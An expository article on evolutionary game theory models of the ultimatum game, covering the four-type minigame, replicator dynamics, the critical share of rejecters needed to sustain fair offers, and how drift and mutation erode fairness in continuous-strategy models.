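# Rejection of unfair offers and the stability of fairness in evolutionary game models

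## The ultimatum game and the models used to study it

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the players divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. The German economist Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment on the game in 1982. Economists have since used it to study fairness. Biologists and mathematicians have used it to ask whether a willingness to reject unfair offers can persist in a population where successful behaviour spreads, even though rejecting an offer lowers the responder's own payoff.

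The rules of the ultimatum game are deliberately simple. *The Economics of Fairness* (Sigmund 2002) describes a version in which an experimenter puts up 100 dollars for two strangers who will probably never meet again. A coin toss picks the proposer, who makes one offer, and the two may not haggle.

Suppose the proposer offers 0.2 of a sum of 1. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 0.8 and the responder gets 0.2. If the responder rejects, both get 0. Rejection therefore punishes the proposer, who loses 0.8, but the responder also loses 0.2. In general, a responder who rejects an offer p loses p, and the proposer loses 1 − p. The proposer loses nine times as much as the responder at an offer of 0.1, four times as much at 0.2, and the same amount at an even split. The lower the offer, the less the responder gives up to punish the proposer. But the responder gets nothing in return. If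 the proposer learns from the loss and offers more next time, the next responder benefits.

### What game theory predicts

A proposer's strategy is an offer. A responder's strategy specifies a response to every possible offer, and most models reduce it to an acceptance threshold q, the smallest offer the responder accepts (experimenters call it the minimum acceptable offer). A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

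Nash equilibrium rules out almost no split in the ultimatum game. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) uses a pie of 40 units and offers from 1 to 40. Suppose the proposer offers 9 and the responder rejects anything below 9. The proposer keeps 31, but would earn nothing by offering 8 and only 30 by offering 10. The responder gets 9, but would get nothing with a higher threshold and still 9 with a lower one, because the proposer's offer would stay the same. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and the same reasoning works for any other offer. All forty splits are therefore Nash equilibria, including the one in which the responder demands the whole pie and the proposer, who would earn nothing either way, hands it over.

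*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a stricter standard. It requires each player's strategy to be a best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when both players follow their strategies. A responder with a threshold of 9 does not meet this standard, because the responder would have to turn down an offer of 5 and get nothing, so the threshold is an empty threat. Only the pair with an offer of 1 and a threshold of 1 meets it. If offers can be any fraction of the sum, including zero, the proposer should offer nothing and the responder should accept. If the players must deal in whole cents, the responder should get at most one cent.

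In experiments, however, most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30 percent (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000, *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*). The rejections are harder to explain than the generous offers, because fear of rejection gives even a selfish proposer good reason to offer more, while a selfish responder has no reason to reject.

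### The minigame and its four types

Evolutionary game theory models a large population in which each player has a strategy and meets others at random, and tracks how the strategies' shares change as the more successful ones spread. It drops the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. The evolution need not be biological; it may be a change in beliefs and norms (*Evolutionary Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002).

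In the model of Nowak and colleagues, each player has an offer p, which they make as proposer, and a threshold q, the smallest offer they accept as responder. Players take each role equally often. When a player with (p₁, q₁) meets one with (p₂, q₂), the first earns 1 − p₁ as proposer if p₁ is at least q₂, and p₂ as responder if p₂ is at least q₁. If an offer is below the responder's threshold, neither player earns anything from it.

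The ultimatum game is hard to analyse by hand with a continuum of offers and thresholds, so much of the theory uses the *minigame*, which allows only a high offer h and a low offer l. All responders accept the high offer and differ only in whether they accept the low one. Combined with the two possible offers, this gives four types of player.

| Type | Offer as proposer | Response to a low offer |
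|---|---|---|
| Selfish | l | accepts |
| Lenient | h | accepts |
| Fair | h | rejects |
| Spiteful | l | rejects |

Papers differ in how they label the types and in the values they give h and l. Nowak and colleagues number the types and call the selfish one "reasonable", while *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (2021) uses HH, HL, LH and LL, with the offer first and the threshold second, so HL is the lenient type. Nowak and colleagues assume that h is below one half. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, set h to one half and l close to zero. Gale and colleagues use a sum of 4, a high offer of 2 and a low offer of 1, so as shares of the sum, h = 1/2 and l = 1/4.

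How well such a reduced game represents the full one is debatable. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* calls simply replacing the full game with a minigame unsatisfactory, and instead treats the full game as containing a family of minigames, one for each equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect. The minigame is probably best understood as a model of one part of the full game, the contest between a fair split and a less fair alternative.

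The next table gives the payoff to the row type when it meets the column type, summed over both roles. Strictly, each entry should be halved, because a player proposes in half of the games and responds in the other half. Papers usually leave out this factor of 1/2 because it scales every payoff equally and affects only the speed of change. The numbers in brackets are for h = 0.4 and l = 0.2.

| | Selfish | Lenient | Fair | Spiteful |
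|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1 (1) | 1 − l + h (1.2) | h (0.4) | l (0.2) |
| **Lenient** | 1 − h + l (0.8) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 − h + l (0.8) |
| **Fair** | 1 − h (0.6) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 − h (0.6) |
| **Spiteful** | 1 − l (0.8) | 1 − l + h (1.2) | h (0.4) | 0 (0) |

When a fair player meets a selfish player, the fair player offers 0.4 as proposer, the selfish player accepts, and the fair player keeps 0.6. As responder, the fair player rejects an offer of 0.2 and earns 0, for a total of 0.6, or 1 − h. A lenient player would have accepted the 0.2 and earned 0.8 in total, so rejecting lowers the fair player's payoff by l. The selfish player earns 0.4 against the fair player, all of it as responder, and 1.2 against a lenient player.

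Some models, such as those of Gale and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues, have separate populations of proposers and responders. Each individual plays only one role, so nobody is "fair" or "selfish" in both, and the populations are described only by the share of proposers who offer high and the share of responders who accept low offers. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) show in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that if offers and thresholds are statistically independent in a single population, they remain so, and the population evolves exactly as two separate populations would, apart from its speed.

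### How strategies spread

Most of the models describe change with the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population, πᵢ the average payoff of that type against a randomly chosen opponent, and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

A type's share of the population grows when the type earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference. Suppose half of the population is selfish and half fair, with h = 0.4 and l = 0.2 as before. Each player meets each type half the time, so a selfish player earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and a fair player earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The average is 0.75, so the fair share grows, at first by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per unit of time.

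For two populations there is one such equation for each. In the minigame of Gale and colleagues, with x the share of proposers who offer high and y the share of responders who accept low offers, they are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The bracket 2 − 3y is the proposer's certain payoff of 2 from a high offer minus the expected payoff from a low offer, which yields 3 if the responder accepts. The bracket 1 − x is the responder's expected gain from accepting low offers, since accepting earns one more unit than rejecting in each game with a low offer.

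In biology, the replicator equation can be read as a model of inheritance, in which payoff is the number of offspring and offspring behave as their parents did. Some imitation rules lead to the same equation. In one given by Hofbauer and Sigmund, a player picks another at random and, if the other has done better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

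Gale and colleagues derive the replicator equation from a simple form of learning. From time to time a player compares its payoff with an aspiration level drawn uniformly from a range of width R, and drops its strategy if the payoff falls short. A player using strategy i, with payoff πᵢ, therefore drops it with probability (M − πᵢ)/R, where M is the top of the range. It then adopts the strategy of a randomly chosen member of the population. If xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i and π̄ is the average payoff, type i loses xᵢ(M − πᵢ)/R and gains xᵢ(M − π̄)/R. The difference is xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/R, which is the replicator equation at a different speed. Gale and colleagues claim only that dynamics of this general kind deserve attention, not that this is the right model of learning. They prefer a model based on reinforcement for laboratory play, where people usually cannot see each other's strategies.

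Under the equation, the ratio of one type's share to another's rises when the first type earns more and falls when it earns less, whatever the rest of the population does. In the payoff table, the spiteful type never earns more than the selfish type, and it earns l less against anyone who offers low. Its share relative to the selfish type therefore shrinks towards zero, which is why Nowak and colleagues mostly leave it out.

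The equation also assumes a population so large that chance has no effect, and it introduces no new types, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Many models of fairness add random change or a small inflow of new strategies, and their results can depend on exactly how they do so.

### What counts as stable

A population in which everyone has the same strategy *resists invasion* if a small minority with any other strategy earns less than the residents. A selfish population resists invasion because, with the numbers above, a resident earns 1 from another resident, while a lenient or spiteful newcomer earns 0.8 and a fair one 0.6.

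Maynard Smith and Price formalized the idea as the *evolutionarily stable strategy* in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions against every possible mutant. First, the mutant must not do better against the resident strategy than the resident strategy does against itself. Second, if the two do equally well there, the resident strategy must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. The fair strategy fails the second condition. In a population of fair players, a lenient mutant earns 1, the same as the residents. A fair player also earns 1 against the lenient mutant, and two lenient players earn 1 each. The fair strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable. Mandal and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a definition suited to separate populations of proposers and responders. In a single round of the minigame,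 the unfair pair of strategies is evolutionarily stable by their definition and the fair pair is not.

When strategies earn equal payoffs, their shares of the population can change at random, a process called *neutral drift*. The replicator equation alone would leave any mixture of lenient and fair players unchanged. In a finite population, chance differences in reproduction or imitation shift the mixture, and selection does not reverse the shift.

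The dynamics are quite different when only selfish and fair players are present, because each type does best when it is common. Let x be the share of fair players. A selfish player earns (1 − x) + xh and a fair player earns (1 − x)(1 − h) + x, and these are equal when x = h. Above that share the fair type takes over the whole population, and below it the selfish type does. Each range is a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting populations that evolve to a given end state. With h = 0.4, fair players must start as more than 40 percent of the population to take over. The low offer l does not affect the boundary, because two selfish players share a total of 1 over their two roles whatever l is, and fair players never accept l. The boundary is higher than the share of rejecters at which proposers start to earn more from high offers, because fair players must also make up for what they lose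 by rejecting low offers.

When two strategies are each stable against the other, the one with the larger basin of attraction is called *risk-dominant*. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) explains that this strategy also earns more when both are equally common. The fair type is risk-dominant over the selfish type whenever h is below one half. At h = 0.4, its basin covers 60 percent of the possible mixtures, so a population that starts evenly split, as in the calculation above, ends with everyone fair. This ranking holds only when the population consists of just selfish and fair players. If lenient players are also present, a fair share above 40 percent is no longer enough to determine the outcome.

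## How many responders must reject for fair offers to pay

A proposer in the minigame who cares only about money compares two payoffs. The high offer always succeeds and leaves the proposer 1 − h. The low offer leaves 1 − l if the responder accepts it and nothing otherwise. Let r be the share of rejecters, meaning all responders who turn down low offers, whatever they themselves offer as proposers. Against a randomly chosen responder, a low offer earns (1 − r)(1 − l) on average. The high offer therefore pays better when

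1 − h > (1 − r)(1 − l), which is the same as r > (h − l)/(1 − l).

The right-hand side is the *critical share of rejecters*. For h = 0.5 and l = 0.1 it is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If 40% of responders reject low offers, a proposer who makes one earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average, more than the 0.5 from an even split. If 50% reject, the proposer earns 0.45.

When r is zero, a low offer earns 1 − l, which is more than the 1 − h earned by a high offer. In a population of only lenient and selfish players, the lenient ones therefore always lose out, however many there are at the start. High offers can survive only where some responders would refuse low ones.

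Nowak and colleagues show that a mixture of lenient and fair players is a Nash equilibrium if the fair players make up at least the critical share, because proposers then gain nothing by offering less. With a high offer of h = 0.4 and a low offer of l = 0.2, the critical share is 0.25. If half of the mixture is fair, a selfish newcomer earns 0.4 as responder and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 as proposer, a total of 0.8, while the residents earn 1. If only a fifth is fair, the newcomer earns 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04, more than the residents, and spreads.

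The formula also fits the model with separate populations. In the equations of Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, the share of high offers grows when fewer than two thirds of responders accept low offers, so more than one third must reject them. For their offers of 1/2 and 1/4, the formula gives the same threshold, (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

### The proposer's gain and loss

A proposer who switches from the high offer to the low one gains h − l if the responder accepts and loses 1 − h if the responder rejects. The switch breaks even when the probability of rejection equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so the critical share is (h − l)/(1 − l).

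The same expression appears in games that don't involve dividing money. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva (2021) study a game in which a passer-by can take a resource from its owner, who can then yield or fight. Taking the resource is no longer worthwhile once the probability of a fight exceeds the resource's value divided by the sum of that value and the passer-by's loss from a fight. They treat the minigame as a case of the same deterrence problem, with the low offer as the attack and rejection as the retaliation. Defenders in their model may also fight with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. It makes no difference to a proposer whether 44 percent of responders always reject or every responder rejects 44 percent of the time.

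Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give an example with 10 euros. A proposer offers 1 euro to a responder who would have accepted 2, and the responder rejects. The responder loses 1 euro, and the proposer loses the 8 euros he would have kept by offering 2. Since the proposer stood to gain only 1 euro from the lower offer, it pays less on average when the probability of rejection is above one in nine. Few rejecters are needed here because the two offers are close together and both leave the proposer with most of the money.

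### How the critical share depends on the two offers

The table gives the proposer's gain and loss for several pairs of offers, with the cost that a rejecter pays each time.

| High offer h | Low offer l | Proposer's gain if the responder accepts | Proposer's loss if the responder rejects | Critical share | Responder's cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
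| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

A higher high offer raises the critical share in two ways, because the proposer has more to gain from cutting the offer and less to lose if the responder rejects the cut. A lower low offer raises the critical share only by increasing the gain. As l approaches zero, the critical share approaches h, which it can never exceed. Mandal and colleagues pair an even split with an offer of almost nothing, so close to half of all responders must be ready to reject, which is about the highest share an even split can require.

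When the low offer is smaller, each rejecter also loses less. If l falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and h stays at 0.5, the critical share rises from 0.375 to 0.44, but the loss from each rejection halves. One way to weigh these effects is to calculate the average responder's loss from rejection when every proposer offers low and the share of rejecters is exactly critical. That loss is l(h − l)/(1 − l). With h = 0.5, it is 0.044 for l = 0.1, 0.075 for l = 0.2, 0.086 for l = 0.3 and 0.067 for l = 0.4. By this measure, the loss needed to deter very small offers is low, even though more responders must reject them, and the loss is highest for moderately unfair offers.

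### When proposers can choose any offer

In the full game a proposer can choose among many low offers, and a high offer h must earn the proposer at least as much as any of them. If every responder accepts h, the share who reject each lower offer l must be at least (h − l)/(1 − l). For an even split, the minimum share is 17 percent for an offer of 0.4, 29 percent for 0.3, 37.5 percent for 0.2, 44 percent for 0.1, and about half for an offer close to zero.

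A minigame can therefore make fairness look more stable than it is. Suppose 40 percent of responders insist on half and the rest accept anything. An offer of 0.2 earns the proposer 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is less than 0.5, so fair offers do better in a minigame with l = 0.2. But an offer of 0.1 earns 0.54, and an offer of almost nothing earns almost 0.6. When all rejecters have the same threshold, the lowest possible offer is the most profitable unfair offer, so enough responders must reject to make even that offer earn less than a fair one.

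The minigame also leaves out responders who reject the high offer. If a share s of responders rejects it, the proposer earns (1 − s)(1 − h) on average from a high offer, and the critical share rises to 1 − (1 − s)(1 − h)/(1 − l). Rejection therefore protects fair offers only if responders reject low offers more often than high ones. For h = 0.5 and l = 0.2, the critical share rises from 0.375 to about 0.44 if 10 percent of responders reject even the equal split.

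The responses a model allows can strongly affect where a population ends up. Vanderschraaf (2025), in *"Anything Goes" in an Ultimatum Game?*, simulated separate populations of proposers and responders with five or ten possible offers. The populations ended most often at the lowest offer when responders could use any pattern of acceptance and rejection, but at offers well above the lowest when responders could use only thresholds. The proposers' calculation is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how many responders still reject low offers by the time proposers have adjusted. The minigame, with its two responder types, is also a threshold model, and that restriction probably favours fairness somewhat.

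In most of the experiments that Vanderschraaf summarises, responders reject offers below 0.2 about half the time and seldom reject offers of 0.4 to 0.5. At these rates, an offer just under 0.2 would earn the proposer about 0.4 on average, compared with nearly 0.5 for an even split and nearly 0.6 for an offer of 0.4. A purely selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer about 0.4.

### Fair against selfish players

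The critical share determines what a proposer should offer, but not whether fair players spread. In a population of only fair and selfish players, fair players spread only if their initial share is above h. This threshold is higher than the critical share because fair players lose money when they reject low offers. Analyzing the proposer and responder roles separately gives the size of that loss.

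Let x be the share of fair players. As proposer, a fair player earns 1 − h and a selfish player earns (1 − x)(1 − l), so the fair player's advantage is x(1 − l) − (h − l). It is positive when x is above the critical share. As responder, the two earn the same from fair proposers, but the fair player forgoes l whenever the proposer is selfish, a disadvantage of (1 − x)l. The sum of the two is x − h, and the replicator equation becomes

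dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − h).

Selfish players therefore win if they start above 1 − h.

The low offer l cancels out because lowering it only moves money between selfish players. With h = 0.4, x = 0.3 and l = 0.2, the fair player gains 0.04 as proposer and loses 0.14 as responder, a net loss of 0.10. With l = 0.1, the fair player loses 0.03 as proposer and 0.07 as responder, so the net loss is still 0.10. If selfish players proposed more often than they responded, l would no longer cancel out, and lowering it would help them.

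In the first of these two cases, x = 0.3, the rejecters exceed the critical share of 0.25, so high offers already earn proposers more than low ones, but the fair type still declines. The gap between the two thresholds, h and the critical share, is l(1 − h)/(1 − l), which here is 0.15. It exists only where each player takes both roles, because in a model with separate populations players don't have to make up for their losses as responders by earning more as proposers.

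The boundary at h can also be explained by what a lone newcomer loses. A lone fair player among selfish ones earns h less than they do, because it offers h − l more than necessary and turns down l. A lone selfish player among fair ones earns 1 − h less than they do. When h is below one half, the selfish newcomer loses more, so the fair type is risk-dominant. *Public Good Games with Incentives* (De Silva and Sigmund, 2010) uses offers of 45 and 15 percent, so fair players win from any share above 45 percent. If the fair type offers 0.3, it needs only a little more than 30 percent of the population to win. At h = 0.5 the two basins are the same size, so an exactly even split has no such advantage, and a norm of offering more than half would be at a disadvantage.

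None of the other pairs of types has a tipping point. Fair players and selfish players each drive out spiteful ones. Lenient and spiteful players settle into a stable mixture in which the spiteful share is h − l. This is below the critical share, so low offers still earn proposers more than high ones, but spiteful players lose the difference by rejecting each other's offers. Nowak and colleagues write that selfish and fair players can both invade this mixture. *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) correctly states that only selfish players can. A fair newcomer would earn the same as a lenient resident except when a spiteful player makes a low offer, which the newcomer would reject, forgoing l.

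### Rejection as costly punishment

Sigmund and colleagues show that the minigame is a special case of a more general game of cooperation and punishment. Two players each decide whether to send the other a gift, which costs the sender c and gives the recipient a larger benefit g. Each player may then fine a partner who sent nothing. The fine costs the partner β and the punisher γ, and neither player receives the money. Without punishment, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by sending nothing, whatever the other does.

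Let r be the share of players who punish. Sending the gift costs c, while withholding it costs rβ on average, where β is the fine. Sending is therefore the better choice when r exceeds c/β, the general form of the critical share. This is possible only if c is below β. If the fine is smaller than the cost of the gift, withholding is better even when everyone punishes, and universal selfishness is the only equilibrium. Sigmund and colleagues remark that public transport satisfies c < β. If a ticket cost 2 euros and the fine were 60, passengers would do best to buy a ticket as long as inspectors checked more than one trip in thirty.

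The ultimatum game fits these terms if the starting point is an accepted low offer, which gives the proposer 1 − l and the responder l. Offering high moves h − l from the proposer to the responder, so it is a gift with c = g = h − l. Rejecting a low offer takes 1 − l from the proposer and l from the responder, so β = 1 − l and γ = l. The ratio c/β is then (h − l)/(1 − l), as before. The condition c < β reduces to h < 1, which holds unless the proposer offers the whole sum.

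| Parameter | General game | Ultimatum minigame | Effect of raising it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | cost of cooperating | h − l | raises the critical share and the share of fair players that can beat selfish ones |
| β | loss to the punished player | 1 − l | lowers both |
| γ | cost of punishing | l | leaves the critical share unchanged, raises the share of fair players that can beat selfish ones |
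| g | benefit to the partner | h − l | changes neither |

The benefit g has no effect because whether a player receives the gift does not depend on their own strategy. It makes cooperation valuable to the group but gives no individual a reason to cooperate, at least while players know nothing about each other's past. In the ultimatum game, even the group gains nothing from a high offer, which only moves money from one player to the other.

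Players who cooperate and punish (the counterpart of the fair type) win against players who do neither if their share starts above (c + γ)/(β + γ). In the ultimatum game, c + γ = h because the extra amount offered, c, and the amount refused, γ, add up to the high offer. Similarly, β + γ = 1 because a rejection destroys the whole sum, of which the proposer loses β and the responder γ. Changing l changes the individual terms but not these totals, which also shows why l cancels.

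In general the three parameters can vary separately, and the cooperative type is risk-dominant only if the fine β exceeds 2c + γ, where c is the cost of cooperating and γ the cost of punishing. Sigmund and colleagues illustrate their results with c = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1. Cooperation then gives the higher payoff once half of the players punish, but the cooperative punishers must start above two thirds to beat the selfish type, so they are not risk-dominant. The thresholds are much lower in an ultimatum game with offers of 0.4 and 0.1, where c = 0.3, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. Fair offers then give the higher payoff once one third of responders reject unfair ones, and fair players beat the selfish type if they start above 40 percent.

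Sigmund and colleagues also study a version with rewards, in which the recipient of a gift can return something worth β to the sender at a cost of γ. Here too, sending the gift is profitable when the share of players who reward exceeds c/β. But rewarding costs γ each time someone cooperates, so when everyone sends gifts, players who never reward earn more than those who do, and universal cooperation with rewards is not an equilibrium. Punishers incur a cost only when someone withholds the gift. Similarly, a rejecter loses nothing when everyone makes high offers, so fair populations can be equilibria, although each stray low offer still leaves the rejecters slightly behind.

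## Why the cost of rejecting undermines a fair population

In a population where every proposer offers high, fair and lenient players earn the same, and only neutral drift changes their shares.

Low offers do turn up, though, through mistakes, experiments or newcomers. A lenient player accepts one and gains l, while a fair player refuses it and gains nothing. If m is the share of proposers who offer low, the lenient type earns lm more than the fair type on average. Under the replicator equation the log of the ratio between their shares grows at the same rate. With L for the lenient share and F for the fair share,

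d ln(L/F)/dt = lm.

The right-hand side is never negative, so low offers raise the ratio of lenient to fair players and nothing in the equation lowers it. Fair players' rejections reduce the payoffs of low proposers, and high offers may earn more than low ones as a result. Lenient players also offer high and get the same benefit, but only fair players lose payoff by rejecting low offers.

With h = 0.4 and l = 0.2, in a population that is 60 percent fair, 35 percent lenient and 5 percent selfish, a selfish player earns 0.71, a lenient player 0.99 and a fair player 0.98. The selfish players die out, but until they do, the lenient type grows relative to the fair type. If repeated episodes of this kind leave 20 percent fair, 75 percent lenient and 5 percent selfish, lenient and fair players still earn 0.99 and 0.98, but a selfish player now earns 1.03, because the fair share has fallen below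 the critical value of 0.25. The selfish type spreads, so m rises and the remaining fair players disappear faster. Lenient players accept low offers, so they cannot stop the selfish type, and in the end everyone is selfish.

### How long the decay takes

If rejecters are above the critical share, low proposers die out under the replicator equation and the decay stops with them. For the decay to continue, something has to keep producing low offers. The calculation below is an illustration and not a published result. It holds low offers at 1 percent, treats all responders as either fair or lenient, and ignores new rejecters arising by mutation. If the share of rejecters starts at r₀, the time until it reaches the critical share is

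T = [ln(r₀/(1 − r₀)) − ln((h − l)/(1 − h))] / (lm).

The second logarithm contains the odds for the critical share. The table gives T for h = 0.5 and m = 0.01. A unit of time is roughly one generation if players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

| Low offer l | Critical share | Time from 90% rejecters | Time from 99% rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 1,350 | 2,550 |
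| 0.1 | 0.44 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 22,000 | 46,000 |

The size of the low offer matters most. When it is 1 percent of the sum, refusing it costs so little that rejecters last about nine times as long as when it is 10 percent, even though more of them have to remain. Raising the initial majority from 90 to 99 percent at most doubles the time. Omitting mutation is most serious in the bottom row, where selection against rejecters is so weak that a small supply of new ones could offset it.

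Low proposers could also arrive in separate bursts, each of which dies out before the next. With h = 0.5 and l = 0.1, a selfish newcomer earns 0.41 less than the residents when 90 percent of them are fair, but only 0.05 less when half of them are. Bursts at that later stage therefore last about eight times as long and do correspondingly more damage. By the same equations, it takes between 500 and 600 bursts of 1 percent to reduce the rejecters from 90 percent to the critical share.

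In small populations, chance acts faster than either process. With l = 0.1 and 1 percent low offers, the lenient type's advantage is one part in a thousand per generation, which is too small to outweigh random variation in a population of 100. Lenient players can therefore disappear through drift as easily as they can spread. If 90 percent of the population starts as rejecters, drift alone lowers their share to the critical 44 percent in about 18 percent of cases. In the other 82 percent, the lenient players die out first, and everyone is fair until a mutation produces another lenient player and drift starts again.

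The same problem arises when proposers and responders form separate populations. In the equations of Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, the log odds of accepting a low offer rise at a rate equal to the share of low offers times the one unit of money that a rejection costs.

### The fair equilibria and the selfish outcome

In the geometric description by Nowak and colleagues, the populations that contain only high proposers form a line from all-fair to all-lenient. The fair Nash equilibria are the segment from the all-fair end down to the critical share of fair players. A population that starts with all the types present ends either all selfish or somewhere on this segment.

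No point on the fair segment is evolutionarily stable, because lenient mutants earn as much as the residents. If a few selfish players enter at a point well inside the segment, they die out and the population returns to it, but with slightly more lenient players than before, and nothing reverses this shift. Drift and repeated mutation move the population along the segment and eventually past the critical share. In the analysis of Nowak and colleagues, the selfish type then takes over completely.

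Moving from a selfish population back to a fair one is much harder, because every kind of newcomer to an all-selfish population earns less than the residents. Fair players could take over only if chance brought their share above h. Spiteful players might in principle build up the critical share of rejecters first, but every proposer they meet offers low, so they lose l in every game as responder. Fair players among high proposers lose l only in the rare games where someone offers low. The conclusion that selfishness wins in the long run depends on this asymmetry, and it also assumes that mutation does not itself keep supplying rejecters.

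*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* shows that the minigames embedded in the full game follow equations of the same form. The same decay should therefore threaten any fair split in the full game, not just one chosen pair of offers.

### Continuous offers and thresholds

When offers p and thresholds q can take any value between 0 and 1, many models use *adaptive dynamics*. The modeller assumes that everyone uses the same strategy (p, q), works out which slightly different mutant would earn the most, and moves the whole population in that direction. *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game* (Page and Nowak, 2001) starts with this standard form. If p is above q, a mutant who offers slightly less keeps more and still has its offers accepted, so p falls. The threshold does not move, because a slightly different q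 would not change which offers the mutant accepts. If p is below q, every offer is rejected, slightly different mutants also earn nothing, and the population drifts.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Pinning control of social fairness in the Ultimatum game*, make a similar argument for a finite population of N players who all meet one another. If the offer p exceeds the threshold q, a single mutant with a lower offer p₁, still above q, earns N(p − p₁) more than a resident. If p is below q, a mutant who offers more than q makes deals with everybody, while the residents make none among themselves. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a stable strategy must have p = q, with the offer slightly above the threshold once small mutations are present. This fixes the offer relative to the threshold, but both can still change together. If everyone offers p, a mutant with a threshold just below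 p earns exactly what the residents earn, like a lenient player in the minigame.

Standard adaptive dynamics cannot say what happens next, because at p = q the payoff jumps. An offer a hair below the common threshold earns nothing, while an offer exactly at the threshold earns 1 − p. Page and Nowak therefore give the population some variety, spreading its offers and thresholds evenly over a small range of width ε around their averages. Where the two ranges overlap, a proposer who raises the offer by a small amount d wins over an extra d/ε of the responders, and each of them is worth 1 − p. The cost is d in every game that would have succeeded anyway, which is small by comparison when ε is small. A responder who raises the threshold by d refuses an extra d/ε of the offers, each worth about q, and gets nothing in return. After a change of time scale, the averages inside this overlap follow

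dp/dt ≈ 1 − p and dq/dt = −q.

Offers rise until they exceed nearly all the thresholds. Thresholds then stop falling, and offers begin to fall because proposers can keep more without losing deals. Once offers are low enough that some are rejected again, thresholds drop a little further. Thresholds never rise in this cycle, so the offer p and the threshold q move along the line p = q towards (0, 0). Thresholds fall at a speed proportional to q, for the same reason that rejecters in the minigame disappear slowly when l is small.

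Page and Nowak's simulations give a similar result. They start 100 players with random strategies, let each play all the others in both roles, and let players reproduce in proportion to payoff, with mutations of up to 0.005 in either direction. The average offer and threshold fall close to zero but stay slightly above it, because mutation keeps thresholds varied and proposers do best by offering about what the most demanding responder requires. In the version of Nowak and colleagues, each player plays about 50 games per role against random partners in each generation. When players have no information about past games, the outcome is again close to (0, 0).

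### How far the slide goes

Models with mutation usually settle above zero, at a distance that depends on the amount of mutation. Wedgwood (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game*, a University College London dissertation, ran the well-mixed simulation with 100 players and six mutation sizes. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2005), in *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, used an infinite population instead and added a term to the replicator equation that spreads strategies out in small random steps.

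Without that term, Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok find a continuous counterpart of the fair segment. Any state in which everyone makes the same offer, and all thresholds lie below it, is at rest. In 100 runs from random starting distributions, the offer settled between 0.12 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.22. Adding mutation leaves a single resting state. The population moves quickly to a state in which offers are nearly uniform, then slowly to the resting state over a time of about 1/σ, where σ is the strength of mutation. The mean offer in the resting state is about 1.64 × σ^0.23. It goes to zero slowly as σ does, and is about 0.07 at σ = 10⁻⁶ and about 0.014 at σ = 10⁻⁹.

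In Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok's model, σ = 0.001 gives a mean offer of 0.317. In their equation 2σ is the mean squared change in a strategy per unit of time, so σ = 0.001 means that strategies change by about 0.045 in a single generation. They understate this when they describe it as a small fraction of the population changing its strategy slightly. The two models can be compared by converting Wedgwood's mutation sizes to the same scale, where σ is the squared width of the mutation range divided by 24.

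| Width of mutation range | Wedgwood: mean offer | Wedgwood: mean threshold | Offer from the formula of Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The two models agree closely in the middle rows, considering how differently they are built. In the top rows, the simulated offers were probably still falling when the simulations ended. At a width of 0.001, the slow stage would take about 24 million generations, and Wedgwood stopped at 100,000. Page and Nowak write that selection lowers the average offer to roughly one divided by the population size, which would be 0.01 for 100 players. None of these simulations came near that.

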